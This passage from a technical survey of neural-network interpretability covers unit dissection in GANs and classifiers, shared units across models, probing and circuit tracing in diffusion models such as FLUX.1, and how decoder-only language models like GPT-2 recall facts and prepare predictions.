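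Objects usually depend on several units together, and a layer of 512 units contains more than 10³⁵ sets of 20. Instead of trying them all, the researchers gave each unit a setting between 0 (leave it alone) and 1 (force it fully). A program adjusted the settings step by step to raise the causal effect, with a penalty for high settings. The researchers then kept the 20 units with the highest final settings.

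The clearest case is a generator of outdoor church scenes. As the researchers removed more tree units, the trees shrank and disappeared while the buildings remained. Removing the same units had this effect in every image. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), Bau, Zhu and colleagues later measured the effect over 10,000 images. Removing the 20 units in layer 4 that best matched trees cut the number of tree pixels by 53.3%. Almost half remained, so other units must also help to draw trees.

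Where a tree had hidden part of a building, the altered image showed plausible walls and windows. Bau and colleagues take this as a strong sign that the generator computes more of a scene than it displays. The experiment does not rule out the possibility that the later layers produce the wall only once the signal for a tree has gone.

Some objects were harder to remove than others. In generated conference rooms, switching off 20 units erased most of the people, curtains and windows, but tables and chairs only became smaller or sparser. Windows in bedrooms were as hard to remove as these tables and chairs. *GAN Dissection* hypothesises that an object is hard to remove when the training photographs of that type of room almost always include it. Almost every conference room has chairs, so the generator probably had few examples from which to learn to draw one without them.

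In *GAN Dissection*, researchers switched on the same 20 door units in layer 4 at different positions in church scenes. On a building, a door usually appeared, with a size, material and orientation that suited the wall. In the sky or on a tree, no door appeared. The disturbance grew as it passed through the network until layer 12, and it had a larger effect near buildings than near trees and sky. The later layers therefore help determine whether a door appears, but the paper leaves open how they suppress one in the sky.

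Removing units that produced flaws also improved the images. In about ten minutes, a person could pick out 20 units in layer 4 for which the images that activated them most had visible flaws. On the images these units affected most, removing them lowered the Fréchet Inception Distance, a statistical measure of how far generated images are from real ones, from 43.16 to 27.14. Removing 20 random units left it at 43.17. Human raters found the repaired image more realistic than the original 72.4% of the time.

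### The order of layers in a generator and a classifier

Bau and colleagues dissected all 14 internal layers of a living-room generator. The table combines their findings with the layer sizes from the 2020 paper.

| Layers | Positions in each map | Units per layer | What the units match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 × 4 | 512 | almost no objects; two units lean towards the ceiling |
| 4 to 7 | 8 × 8 to 32 × 32 | 512, then 256 in layer 7 | many objects and parts of objects |
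| 10 to 14 | 64 × 64 to 256 × 256 | 128, falling to 32 | materials, edges and colours |

The 2020 paper applies the same method, segmentation network and threshold rule to a generator of kitchen images and to VGG-16, a convolutional network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. In VGG-16, the number of object classes with a matching unit was highest in the last of the 13 convolutional layers, at 51, compared with 28 two layers earlier. The number of object parts with a matching unit peaked slightly earlier, at 25 in the eleventh layer, compared with 22 in the thirteenth. This is broadly the order found in InceptionV1. In the kitchen generator, matches peaked at layer 5 of 15, which had 19 units for whole objects, 41 for parts, six for colours and one for a material.

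The generator's layers only partly follow a classifier's order in reverse. Object units give way to units for materials, edges and colours as the network approaches the pixels, which fits a reversal. But a reversed classifier would have the most object units in its first layer, and the generator's first layer is entangled, meaning that its units do not correspond one-to-one with objects.

The most likely reason is that the two networks differ at the end farthest from the image. A classifier ends in labels that people chose, and objects are good evidence for those labels. Snow and mountains, for example, suggest a ski resort. A generator starts from random numbers with no assigned meaning. Those numbers determine whether the room will have a sofa, but training doesn't require any single first-layer unit to represent the sofa.

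The comparison also leaves out the last three layers of VGG-16, which turn the convolutional maps into a label. Their units have no position in the image, so dissection cannot score them. These layers are the natural counterpart of the generator's first layers, and their units might look just as entangled.

Part of the difference may come from the measurement. Each position in a first-layer map of the generator covers 64 × 64 pixels, so even a unit devoted to lamps could not outline one. The only two first-layer units that matched anything matched the ceiling, which is large and stays at the top of the picture. Object units are also most numerous at the same scale in both networks, with one position covering 16 × 16 pixels in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 and in layer 5 of the kitchen generator. That may be a convenient scale for representing objects in a scene, or the IoU score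 may favour maps of that resolution. Switching groups of first-layer units on and off would be a better test, because it does not require a unit's map to have the shape of the object.

It is also unclear whether the generator reverses VGG-16's order of objects and parts. Both peak around the same layer in the generator, and the gap between them in VGG-16 was small.

### Detecting an object and drawing one

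Both networks have units that match trees. In VGG-16, such a unit responds to an existing picture, while in the generator it is active before the picture exists and helps determine what the picture will contain. The 2020 paper gives the example of a kitchen unit whose active area matches lampshades, though the unit is not detecting them because none have been drawn yet.

Ablating units removes an object from the generator's scenes, but in the classifier, VGG-16, it removes the ability to recognise a kind of scene. Bau and colleagues looked for the units in VGG-16's last convolutional layer whose removal most damaged its ability to tell ski resorts from other scenes. The four most important were detectors for snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing them lowered accuracy on this task from 81.4% to 64.0%. Removing the top 20 lowered it to 53.5%, where guessing gives 50%, yet accuracy over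 all 365 scene types barely changed (from 53.3% to 52.6%). Keeping only those 20 units and removing the other 492 left ski-resort accuracy at 77.7%. The same pattern held on average across all 365 scene types.

In both the classifier and the generator, a few units out of 512 have a large effect on one category. The similarity is loose, because the researchers chose the classifier's units by how much damage removing them caused and the generator's tree units by how well they matched trees.

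Another difference is that a detector can be wrong about what is in a picture. The researchers changed the pixels of a ski resort photograph too slightly for a person to notice, but enough that VGG-16 labelled it a bedroom. The units for snow, mountains, houses and trees became less active, while units for beds, heads and sofas became active where there were none. A generator's sofa unit cannot make this kind of mistake because it has no input picture, so it can only fail by not producing a sofa.

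The term "detector" overstates how reliably even the classifier's units identify objects. Unit 150 in VGG-16 responds to aeroplanes, although the network never received that label. A simple threshold on its activation separated ImageNet's two aeroplane classes from the other 998 with 85.6% accuracy, with aeroplane and non-aeroplane images weighted equally. If the unit misses 14.4% of aeroplanes and wrongly accepts 14.4% of other images, only about one in 85 images above the threshold would show an aeroplane, because only about one ImageNet photograph in 500 does.

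Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) made this criticism more generally. They examined units that network dissection had labelled as object detectors in VGG-16 and GoogLeNet (InceptionV1), and found that these units missed many examples of their object and raised many false alarms. The name of the best-matching object is therefore an incomplete description of what a unit responds to. The units could still be important, since the ski-resort result depends on what happens when they are removed.

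A unit's activation is also an imperfect predictor of whether its object will appear. In the kitchen generator, the activation of one window unit predicted with 78.2% accuracy whether the image would contain a large window. The generator often drew large windows while this unit was inactive, so other units can apparently produce them too.

Tracing circuits in a generator therefore starts from a different place than it did for InceptionV1's curve detectors. To explain what a tree unit draws, a researcher has to follow the weights leading out of it through all the layers that turn its signal into leaves and branches.

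### Rosetta neurons

Dissection can find only the objects that its segmentation network knows, and it examines one network at a time. Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues (2023), in *Rosetta Neurons*, compared units in different networks directly, without labels. They used three GANs (BigGAN, StyleGAN2 and StyleGAN-XL) and five networks that take in images:

- a ResNet-50 classifier trained on ImageNet labels;
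- a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer trained with DINO, a method that uses no labels and teaches a network to give similar outputs for different crops of one picture;
- MAE, a vision transformer trained to fill in hidden patches;
- the ResNet-50 version of CLIP, trained to match pictures with captions.

The procedure starts with a GAN, which generates 1,600 images. The researchers record the maps of all its units as it does so, then give the finished images to one of the other networks and record its maps too. They enlarge the smaller map of each pair to the size of the larger one. The similarity of unit u in the GAN and unit v in the other network is the Pearson correlation

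corr(u, v) = Σ(u − ū)(v − v̄) / √( Σ(u − ū)² · Σ(v − v̄)² ),

where the sums run over every position in every image, and ū and v̄ are the units' average activations. A value of 1 means that the two units rise and fall together perfectly. Their overall strength makes no difference, and they can be at any depth.

A GAN unit and a unit in another network match only if each is among the five units in its own network that correlate most with the other. To find units common to several networks, the researchers keep the GAN units that have a match in each of them. Finally, they group GAN units that match one another, because a network often has several units for the same thing.

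About 50 concepts typically remained. For images of the tench, a kind of fish, they included the fish and a person's head, hand and shirt, as well as contours, shading and skin tone. A segmentation network would have had no category for the last three.

Fifty is small compared with the number of units in these networks. The smallest vision transformers in a later study have about 40,000 units in their MLPs, and the DINO and MAE transformers are of similar size, so fifty units would be about one in 800. The true share is somewhat higher, because one concept can cover several units and because the researchers built separate dictionaries for different kinds of image. Even so, for nearly all the units in these networks, the method could not find a counterpart in every other network.

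The researchers also used the matches to control a GAN. They took a photograph of a dog, recorded the matched units' maps in an image-reading network, and searched for input numbers that would produce similar maps in a GAN trained only on cats. The GAN produced a cat in the dog's pose, because the matched units included ones for noses, ears and outlines. To remove the beer from a glass, they lowered the target map for the relevant unit and searched again. They searched for inputs rather than overwriting the units directly, as *GAN Dissection* had done, because overwriting produced visible flaws in large GANs trained on varied images. The clean removal of trees from Progressive GAN's churches may therefore be partly due to its narrow training data.

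Correlation can also be misleading. In one image of a dog with its mouth closed, the tongue units in both StyleGAN-XL and a DINO network were active where the tongue would have been, perhaps because both units respond to the surroundings in which tongues usually appear.

The choice of images could also bias the comparison towards agreement, because the image-reading networks were given only images the GAN had generated. If the GAN never generates a certain object, a classifier's unit for that object may hardly vary across the 1,600 images, and the comparison will not reveal the disagreement. The method also cannot match two GANs directly, because there is no simple way to make both generate the same image.

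### Shared units in larger networks

In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) returned to the question with newer generators and much larger networks. The 2023 method had failed on diffusion models, which build an image over many passes, so the new study used diffusion transformers that need only one. It compared them with OpenCLIP, DINOv2 and Pixio, three families of vision transformer trained in different ways, using 50,000 images and a stricter rule that required each unit in a pair to be the other's single nearest neighbour.

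To test the effect of using generated images, the researchers also matched OpenCLIP with DINOv2 twice, once on real photographs and once on images from a diffusion model. The generated images produced about 93% as many matches, and the two sets of matches overlapped by about 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. Generated images therefore did not inflate the count in this test. However, both networks take images as input, and the limited range of images a generator can produce is most concerning when the generator is one of the two networks being matched. There is no simple way to run that comparison on real photographs.

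Some matches will appear whatever the networks contain, because the most strongly correlated pair of units is always a pair of mutual nearest neighbours, however weak the correlation. To measure this effect, Dravid and colleagues shuffled the positions in one network's data so that the two networks' activations no longer corresponded to the same inputs. Only about 20 to 100 matches remained, and their number did not grow steadily with size as it did in the unshuffled data. Untrained networks also produced few matches.

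In the trained networks, the number of shared units followed a power law,

shared units = c · N^α,

where N is the number of units in each network and α was between about 0.5 and 0.7. With α = 0.6, a network with ten times as many units has about four times as many shared ones, so the shared fraction falls by 60%. The vision models ranged from about 40,000 to 600,000 units. Language models, which the researchers compared only with one another, followed a similar law.

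A low fraction of matching units does not necessarily mean that two networks have learned different things. The researchers also compared pairs of Pythia language models that had the same design and training data and differed only in their random seed. About 9% of units matched in the 160-million-parameter version (3,156 of 36,864), and about 5% in the 410-million-parameter version. If models this similar share so few units, a small overlap between a GAN and a classifier is weak evidence that their different tasks led them to learn different things.

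Dravid and colleagues explain the power law with a model based on superposition. They assume that a feature's importance falls off as r^(−β), where r is its rank by importance and β is greater than 1. A network has limited capacity to give features clean units of their own, and it uses most of this capacity on the most important features. The number of clean features then grows as N^(1/β), so the measured exponents correspond to a β between about 1.4 and 2. Separately trained networks share the clean units but mix the remaining features differently.

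The model also predicts that shared units should become more selective as networks grow, while the rest become more mixed. To test this in vision models, the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 look at the 20 images that excited each unit most and judge whether a single visual feature explained them. As networks grew, the proportion of units that passed rose among the shared units and fell among the others. GPT-5.4 also predicted which of ten new images would excite a unit, and was right 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

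This supports the model, but a unit's strongest responses can be misleading, as they may have been for InceptionV1's cat and car unit. The falling fraction may also have a cause other than superposition. If larger networks have more specific units, as Cammarata's retrained classifiers did, two large networks may divide the same subject differently among their units, leaving fewer one-to-one matches.

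The new study adds little about how units are ordered by depth. Shared units appeared throughout OpenCLIP, and their distribution varied across model sizes with no consistent pattern.

The training method influences which features models share. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a single dictionary of features trained on several vision models at once, which avoids having to match individual units. Some features were active in only one model. Those specific to DINOv2 included lines converging towards a vanishing point, depth cues and the tilt of the image. DINOv2 learns by comparing different views of the same picture, which would favour geometric features. Its successor, DINOv3, was the exception in the 2026 study because the number of units it shared with diffusion models did not rise steadily with model size. DINOv3's training adds constraints on its intermediate representations,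 and Dravid and colleagues suspect that these change how features are distributed among its units.

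## Diffusion models: where image content is decided

A diffusion model runs the same network many times to make one image, so specifying where a feature appears requires both a layer and a time step, t. This step counts down during generation. In most of the models below, it starts near 1,000, when the image is pure noise, and ends at 0, when the image is clean.

### One denoising step

Let x_t be the noisy picture at time t, a_t the number that sets how much of the image remains in it, and ε̂ the network's prediction of the noise. Subtracting the predicted noise gives an estimate of the finished image:

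x̂ = (x_t − √(1 − a_t) · ε̂) / √a_t.

Early estimates are poor. When noise hides almost everything, the prediction with the smallest squared error corresponds to an average over all the images that could lie underneath, which looks like a blur. The program therefore mixes the estimate with the predicted noise again, at a slightly lower noise level:

x_next = √a_next · x̂ + √(1 − a_next) · ε̂.

This is the deterministic version of the procedure, known as DDIM. Other versions add fresh noise at each step. Under DDIM, the starting noise and the prompt completely determine the final image, so in one sense its content is decided before the first step. Experiments are still needed to find how early the content can be read from the network's activations and how late an intervention can still change it.

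### Editing at the bottleneck of a U-Net

The first half of a U-Net shrinks its feature maps in stages and the second half enlarges them again. Skip connections carry maps from the first half directly to the second. The smallest maps, in the middle, form the bottleneck.

Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022), in *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space*, edited images by adding a shift Δh to the bottleneck's activations, which they call h-space. They left the diffusion model unchanged and trained a small extra network to produce the shift. Training used CLIP to favour shifts that changed the image in the way that "smiling face" differs from "face". The same shift made different people smile. Scaling it changed the size of the smile, and adding two shifts changed two attributes at once. The shift was roughly the same at every time step.

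Kwon and colleagues could not get this effect by shifting the predicted noise. Adding Δ to ε̂ changes the first term of x_next by −√a_next · √(1 − a_t)/√a_t · Δ and the second by +√(1 − a_next) · Δ. Neighbouring steps have almost equal values of a, so the two changes nearly cancel. They therefore applied the edit only to the first term, the estimate of the finished image. *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023) reports that bottleneck edits also work when applied to both terms, and that limiting them to the first term mainly makes them stronger.

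Eighty participants compared these edits with those of a method that retrains the whole model. They preferred these edits in 95% of comparisons for ordinary changes to faces and 77% for churches. But CLIP defined what counted as a smile, so the experiment shows that the bottleneck is a good place to control a smile, not that the network has a separate feature for one. Each model also produced only one kind of image, such as faces or bedrooms, which may make clean edits easier, as it may have for Progressive GAN.

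Kwon and colleagues edited only the early, noisy part of the process. They stopped once x̂ closely resembled the finished image, since little of the content could change after that. Content can remain readable in the activations after this point. In *Through Van Gogh's Eyes* (2026), the bottleneck activations for different artists' styles form separate clusters at every time step.

### Matching parts of objects

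A second line of work reads the activations of diffusion models without editing them. In *Emergent Correspondence from Image Diffusion*, Tang, Jia and colleagues (2023) chose a point in one photograph, such as a cat's left eye, and looked for the same part in another. They added noise to both photographs, ran the network once on each, and picked the position in the second whose activation vector was most similar to the one at the chosen point, measured by the cosine of the angle between them. A match counts as correct if its distance from the right position is at most a tenth of the object's size.

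On SPair-71k, a standard test with 18 kinds of object, Stable Diffusion 2.1 matched 59.5% of points correctly with no training for the task. OpenCLIP, trained on the same collection of images, matched 41.4%. ADM, a diffusion model trained on ImageNet without labels, scored 52.0%, while DINO, trained on the same images, scored 36.7%. Because the models in each pair shared training images, the data does not explain the advantage. Tang and colleagues conjecture that denoising requires informative features at every pixel, whereas DINO and CLIP learn by comparing whole images. The networks' architectures also differ, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training objective.

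Gan, Tu and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on diffusion transformers in *Unleashing Diffusion Transformers for Visual Correspondence by Modulating Massive Activations*. The table gives the layer and time step each team chose after a search, with scores on SPair-71k.

| Model | Layer | Time step | Raw features | After normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 (U-Net) | 2nd of 4 upsampling blocks | 261 | 59.5% | not needed |
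| ADM (U-Net) | 5th of 18 upsampling blocks | 101 | 52.0% | not needed |
| PixArt-α (transformer) | block 14 of 28 | 141 | 35.6% | 55.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 (transformer) | block 9 of 24 | 340 | 24.8% | 54.9% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 (transformer) | block 23 of 38 | 380 | 39.8% | 58.3% |
| FLUX.1 (transformer) | block 28 of 57 | 260 | 29.9% | 63.6% |

In the transformers, the best layers for recognising parts of objects lie near the middle. In the U-Nets they come soon after the bottleneck, although Tang and colleagues searched only the second half of the network. Object features in a classifier are most common near the end, whereas the late layers of a diffusion model have to turn their input back into something image-like. When Tang and colleagues matched exact points on the same surface seen from two viewpoints, Stable Diffusion worked best one block later and at t = 0, so fine detail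 is easiest to read in later layers and at lower noise.

These experiments add moderate noise to a finished photograph, so the best time step for reading an object shows what the network can recognise, not when the object is determined during generation. The noise also removes information. *CleanDIFT* (2024) describes features that come from clean images and do not depend on the time step. They outperform ordinary diffusion features, even when those are taken at their best time step. Giving an unmodified model a clean image with a non-zero time step did not help. *Diffusion Trajectory Modeling for Semantic Correspondence* (2026), by contrast, follows each patch's features through all the time steps, on the grounds that their order holds information that no single step provides.

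The raw scores in the table are low because, in all four transformers, one or a few coordinates have very large values at every position in the image. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, coordinate 676 averages about −44.5, while the median coordinate is around 0.2. Such a coordinate dominates the cosine similarity between patches. As an invented example, suppose two patches both have a value of 40 in one coordinate, and the remaining parts of their vectors are perpendicular and each have length 10. Their cosine similarity is 1600/1700, or 0.94, even though they share only that one coordinate.

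Diffusion transformers already contain an operation that corrects this problem. Before each sublayer, the network normalises its activations and rescales every coordinate by amounts it calculates from the time step and, in most designs, the prompt. Gan and colleagues read the features after this operation. For FLUX.1, using the time step alone raised the score from 29.9% to 60.9%, while using the prompt alone lowered it to 20.3%. The full method, which also sets the few remaining outliers to zero, reached 67.1%. The information was therefore already in the activations, but a method that worked on U-Nets had failed to extract it.

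### Aligning a generator with an image encoder

Diffusion transformers also come to resemble image encoders somewhat without being trained to do so. *Representation Alignment for Generation* (Yu, Kwak et al., 2024) compared SiT, a close relative of the diffusion transformer, with the image encoder DINOv2. Linear probes for ImageNet classes were most accurate at layer 20 of SiT's 28 layers and quickly got worse after that, but even the best was much less accurate than probes on DINOv2. The two networks were weakly similar when measured by shared nearest neighbours. Their similarity rose with SiT's size and training time, but even after seven million training steps it was lower than the similarity between DINOv2 and another encoder, MoCo v3.

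Yu and colleagues then imposed the similarity. Their method, REPA, gives the frozen encoder a clean image and the diffusion transformer a noisy version of it. For each patch n, let y_n be the encoder's output and h_n the transformer's activations at a chosen layer. A small trainable network P converts h_n into a vector that can be compared with y_n, and the training objective becomes

denoising error − λ · average over n of sim(y_n, P(h_n)),

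where sim is a similarity such as the cosine and λ was usually 0.5. The encoder is needed only during training.

With REPA, the largest SiT model reached a Fréchet Inception Distance (FID, where lower is better) of 7.9 after 400,000 steps. Without it, the model needed seven million steps to reach 8.3, hence the paper's figure of a 17.5-fold speed-up. The speed-up for the original diffusion transformer was about eightfold.

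In a 24-layer SiT, moving the alignment from layer 8 to layer 16 raised the accuracy of linear probes at the aligned layer from 68.1% to 71.1%, but worsened FID from 10.0 to 12.1. Yu and colleagues suggest that early alignment leaves the remaining layers free to work on fine detail. Probe accuracy in the ordinary model falls after layer 20, which fits this explanation. Making a generator more like an encoder is therefore useful only up to a certain depth.

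Only the weak similarity before REPA is applied is evidence about whether generators and encoders converge, because REPA's objective directly rewards similarity. The speed-up suggests only that an encoder's features are useful for removing noise and that a diffusion model is slow to learn equally useful ones on its own. Extra training data cannot fully explain the benefit, because aligning with DINO, which was trained only on ImageNet, still cut FID from 18.8 to 11.9. Aligning with DINOv2 cut it further, to about 10.

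Gan and colleagues found a hint of convergence in FLUX.1, a model they had not altered. Adding DINOv2's features to those of Stable Diffusion 3.5 raised its matching score from 64.6% to 72.2%, but adding them to FLUX.1's raised its score by only half a point. They infer that FLUX.1's features already resemble DINOv2's, perhaps because FLUX.1 is large and was trained for a long time, or because the two models' training data overlap.

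### Sparse autoencoders over denoising time

Probes and matching tests show that content is present at a layer but do not divide it into separate features. SAEs can attempt this, but their usual form was developed on language models and makes two assumptions that do not hold for text-to-image models: that the network runs once per prediction, and that a person can label a feature by reading the text that activates it.

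Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, trained separate SAEs for the start, middle and end of Stable Diffusion 1.4's 50-step generation process. They did this at the U-Net's bottleneck and at one block on either side of it. To label the features, they generated images, used other vision models to outline the objects, and recorded which objects overlapped with the area where each feature was active.

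With these labels, they could use activations from the first step, when x̂ showed nothing recognisable, to predict roughly where each object in the prompt would appear. For the prompt "Several men walking on the dirt with palm trees in the background", they obtained outlines of the men, the dirt and the trees. Some trace of the layout had to exist at this step because the starting noise helps to determine it, but it is surprising that the network had already turned that trace into a rough map of objects.

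They then tested whether the features affected the image. To confine an object to one quarter of the picture, they added its feature directions to the activations there and subtracted them everywhere else. This worked in the early steps. By the middle steps the composition was fixed, but adding a style feature everywhere still changed the style. In the final steps, the interventions changed only small details of texture. This progression from objects to surface detail resembles the one across Progressive GAN's layers, but here it happens over time, as the same layers are used repeatedly.

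*Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning* (Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues, 2025) reports a different problem with FLUX.1, where more than 99% of a standard SAE's features never became active. Most of the variation in the residual stream lay in a few dozen directions, so the SAE could reconstruct much of it with fewer than 1,000 features. Rescaling the activations so that all directions varied equally cut the share of dead features to below 30%. Gan and colleagues had much the same difficulty with cosine similarity, where a few large coordinates also hid the rest.

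To label the features, Shabalin and colleagues showed a vision-language model images with the active areas painted blue. By this measure, SAE features were easier to interpret than individual MLP units, though a few units scored extremely well. This is some evidence against extending Cammarata's claim about clean units to image generators, but the test used only the images that activated each unit most strongly, which can mislead.

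Steering with these features did not always work. An anime feature changed the picture for the prompt "A cartoon" but not for "A person". Shabalin and colleagues suggest that a feature in a later layer has little effect unless earlier layers have already produced something related to it.

### Tracing circuits in FLUX.1

If a feature's effect depends on other features, the next step is to find out which ones. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, adapted circuit tracing, a method from language models, to do this. An SAE describes activations at one point but not how an MLP turns one set of features into the next. A transcoder replaces the MLP with a wider network in which few units are active at a time:

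z = ReLU(W₁x′ + b₁), MLP output ≈ W₂z + b₂.

Here x′ is the MLP's input after adjustment for the time step, and each entry of z is a feature. The adjustment is the main change from the language-model version. It multiplies and shifts each coordinate by amounts that depend on t, so one transcoder can work for all the steps. Without it, transcoders for text tokens had twice the error or needed several times as many active features.

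FLUX.1's first 19 blocks process text tokens and image tokens with separate weights, and the two streams exchange information only through attention. Mazur and colleagues trained a transcoder for each stream in the first 16 blocks. They held the attention pattern and normalisation scale fixed for a given image and time step, so that the input to any chosen feature is a sum of contributions from earlier features, the prompt, the noisy picture and the transcoders' errors, plus a constant. The largest contributions form a graph.

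They built such graphs for 20 image features at each of the four steps used by FLUX.1 schnell, the fast version of the model. Sources in the text stream supplied 89.9% of the total contribution in the first step, counted without regard to sign, and 5.4% in the last. Some of this drop is inevitable, because the picture starts as noise and has little to contribute. Interventions give stronger evidence that the text acts early. Suppressing the text features for "cat" during the first two steps removed the cat from 72.2% of images, while suppressing them during the last two removed it from none of 36. The shift away from text sources was similar in the slower FLUX.1 dev. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the text stream still supplied about 36% in the final step, so models differ in how completely they stop relying on the prompt.

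The graphs also suggested combinations of features that worked where changing one did not:

- **Dog to cat.** Suppressing the dog features on prompts for a dog usually removed the dog but produced a cat in only one of 36 images. The graph for a cat feature contained a text feature, active on the word "dog", that inhibited it. Reversing this feature alone never produced a cat. Reversing it while suppressing the dog features produced one in 36.1% of images. The strengths differed between conditions, so the comparison does not isolate the inhibiting feature's contribution.
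- **Baseball bat.** Suppressing features that were active on the words "baseball bat" often replaced the bat with something else or removed it. Suppressing features for related words, such as "glove" and "batter", left a bat-shaped object without its identity, such as a plain wooden stick, in 87.5% of images. A search for features active on "baseball bat" would not have found these.
- **White stop sign.** FLUX.1 tends to draw stop signs red whatever the prompt says. Over eight prompts of this kind, the requested colour appeared in 36.2% of images normally and in 56.2% after suppression of one red feature. Adding three text features from the graph raised this to 82.1%.

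In the most demanding comparison, part of the colour experiment, three features chosen only because they tended to be active together with the red one achieved 76.7%, which is not significantly worse than the graph's choice. The graph's choice destroyed the object less often, in 13.8% of images against 21.7%, but it still ruined the strawberry in all 30 attempts at a blue one, presumably because strawberries are recognised partly by their redness. The graph's choice had a clearer lead in FLUX.1 dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, as judged by a vision-language model.

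These circuits are much less complete than the one for InceptionV1's curve detectors. For features in the image stream, earlier features account for only 46% of the input in the simplified graphs, and error terms for another 30%. Because the attention pattern is held fixed, a graph can show which information moved from text to image but not why attention selected it. The graphs also leave out FLUX.1's 38 later blocks, which process text and image together. Mazur and colleagues chose their cases after inspecting about 2,000 features and 150 graphs, so the successful cases can't be used to estimate how often the method succeeds.

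## Decoder-only transformers: from reading the input to predicting the output

A decoder-only transformer predicts each token in a single pass, whereas a diffusion model determines the content of an image over many passes. All the computation that turns the input text into a prediction therefore happens between the transformer's first layer and its last.

Take the prompt "The capital of Germany is". GPT-2, a family of language models that OpenAI released in 2019, cuts it into five tokens and assigns each one a vector. In the largest version, the vectors have 1,600 numbers and pass through 48 layers. The prediction of the sixth token depends on the final vector h at the last position, through one score for every token in the vocabulary:

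score(Berlin) = w_Berlin · h,

where w_Berlin is the row for "Berlin" in the output matrix W_U, also called the unembedding. Softmax turns the 50,257 scores into probabilities. At the start, the vector at the last position encodes only the word "is" and its place in the sentence. By the end, attention must have brought in the word "capital" and the country, and some component must have supplied the fact.

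*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024) proposes that language models turn input into a prediction in four stages. The first layers join neighbouring tokens into words and names. The next layers build up features from the context. From about the middle onwards, the model converts these features into candidates for the next token, and the last layers sharpen the choice. Lad and colleagues studied three families of decoder-only models (GPT-2, Pythia and Microsoft's Phi), with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They describe the stages as overlapping and as an average pattern that particular kinds of token may not follow.

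### From tokens to a fact

"Germany" is a single token in GPT-2's vocabulary, but rarer names are split into pieces that the model has to combine. This requires attention to nearby tokens, and Lad and colleagues found that the share of attention going to the previous five tokens was highest in the early layers. They also examined individual attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer, and found one in an early layer of Pythia 2.8B that appears to specialise in joining pieces. In test sequences that ended with a four-token word, the last piece attended most strongly to the first. This pattern did not appear in sequences without such a word at the end.

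Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for where a model retrieves a fact. They ran a prompt normally and saved all its vectors. Then they ran it again with random noise added to the vectors of the subject, which would be "Germany" in the example, and this made the correct answer much less likely. Finally, they repeated the noisy run, restoring one saved vector at a time, and measured how much of the answer's probability returned. Restoring vectors had a large effect in two places. One was the last position in the late layers, as expected, since the model makes its prediction there. The other was the last token of the subject in the middle layers, where the MLPs contributed most of the effect.

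Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) traced the route between these two places in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They blocked attention between chosen positions, a few layers at a time, to find out when the prediction depended on it. Their account has three steps:

1. Early MLPs add many attributes of the subject to the vector at its last token.
2. Information about the relation, such as "capital of", reaches the last position.
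3. Attention heads in later layers extract the matching attribute from the subject's vector and add it to the last position.

On this account, the vector above "Germany" could come to represent Europe, the German language and Berlin before the model selects the capital. Word order probably affects how much of this is necessary. In "Germany's capital is", the attention mask prevents the vector above "Germany" from using the word "capital", so any attributes stored there must work for whatever question follows. In "The capital of Germany is", the relation comes first, so the model could start selecting the capital at "Germany".

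The evidence on where the fact is stored is mixed. Meng and colleagues changed individual facts by editing the weights of a single middle MLP, which suggests a definite location. But Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found that the layers with the strongest effects in the restoration test were not reliably the best ones to edit. In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) tried to explain, unit by unit, how a model looks up which sport an athlete plays, and largely failed. Shone and Dunlap (2026) are more optimistic, reporting in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that models implement facts in a way that is distributed over many units but still interpretable.

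### Preparing the next token

Once information about Berlin has reached the last position, the model must score "Berlin" above every other token. Each MLP unit multiplies a fixed vector w_out by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream. Multiplying w_out by W_U gives one number per token in the vocabulary, which shows how strongly the unit raises or lowers that token's score. Lad and colleagues call a unit a prediction neuron if it strongly raises the scores of a few tokens and has little effect on the rest, and a suppression neuron if it strongly lowers the scores of a few.

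Prediction neurons appear around the middle of the models and are most common at about 85% of the depth. Suppression neurons outnumber them in the last layers. In some Pythia models, the predicted probabilities become more evenly spread at the end, so suppression may also correct overconfidence. The proportions vary widely between model families. In Phi models, prediction neurons make up nearly 15% of the units in a layer, at least five times the share in GPT-2.

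This method counts only a unit's direct effect on the output, so it could miss an early unit that matters just as much to the prediction by changing what later layers do. The rise in prediction neurons therefore shows where models affect the output directly, which may not be where they compute the answer.

Lad and colleagues also tested whether these units work together. They trained linear probes on 32 prediction and suppression neurons in GPT-2 XL to predict whether the next token would be the ending "-ing". Probes that combined several units were more accurate than probes on any single unit. Some combinations were even more accurate than the model itself, though this means less because only the probes were trained specifically on that distinction.

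### Deleting and swapping layers

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad and colleagues altered four trained GPT-2 models and four trained Pythia models. They either deleted one layer, so that the residual stream skipped it, or swapped the order of two neighbouring layers. Without retraining, the models generally retained 72–95% of their original prediction accuracy, and those with more layers lost less.

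The first layer was an exception, because without it predictions became spread over many tokens and nearly useless. Lad and colleagues regard this layer as an extension of the step that turns tokens into vectors, so every later layer depends on it. This is especially plausible for Pythia, whose attention and MLP run in parallel, so the first MLP receives only the current token's vector and can do little more than refine it.

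The residual stream helps to explain why the middle layers are so tolerant. Let f be what one layer adds to the stream and g what the next one adds. In the normal order, a vector h becomes

h + f(h) + g(h + f(h)).

In the reverse order, it becomes

h + g(h) + f(h + g(h)).

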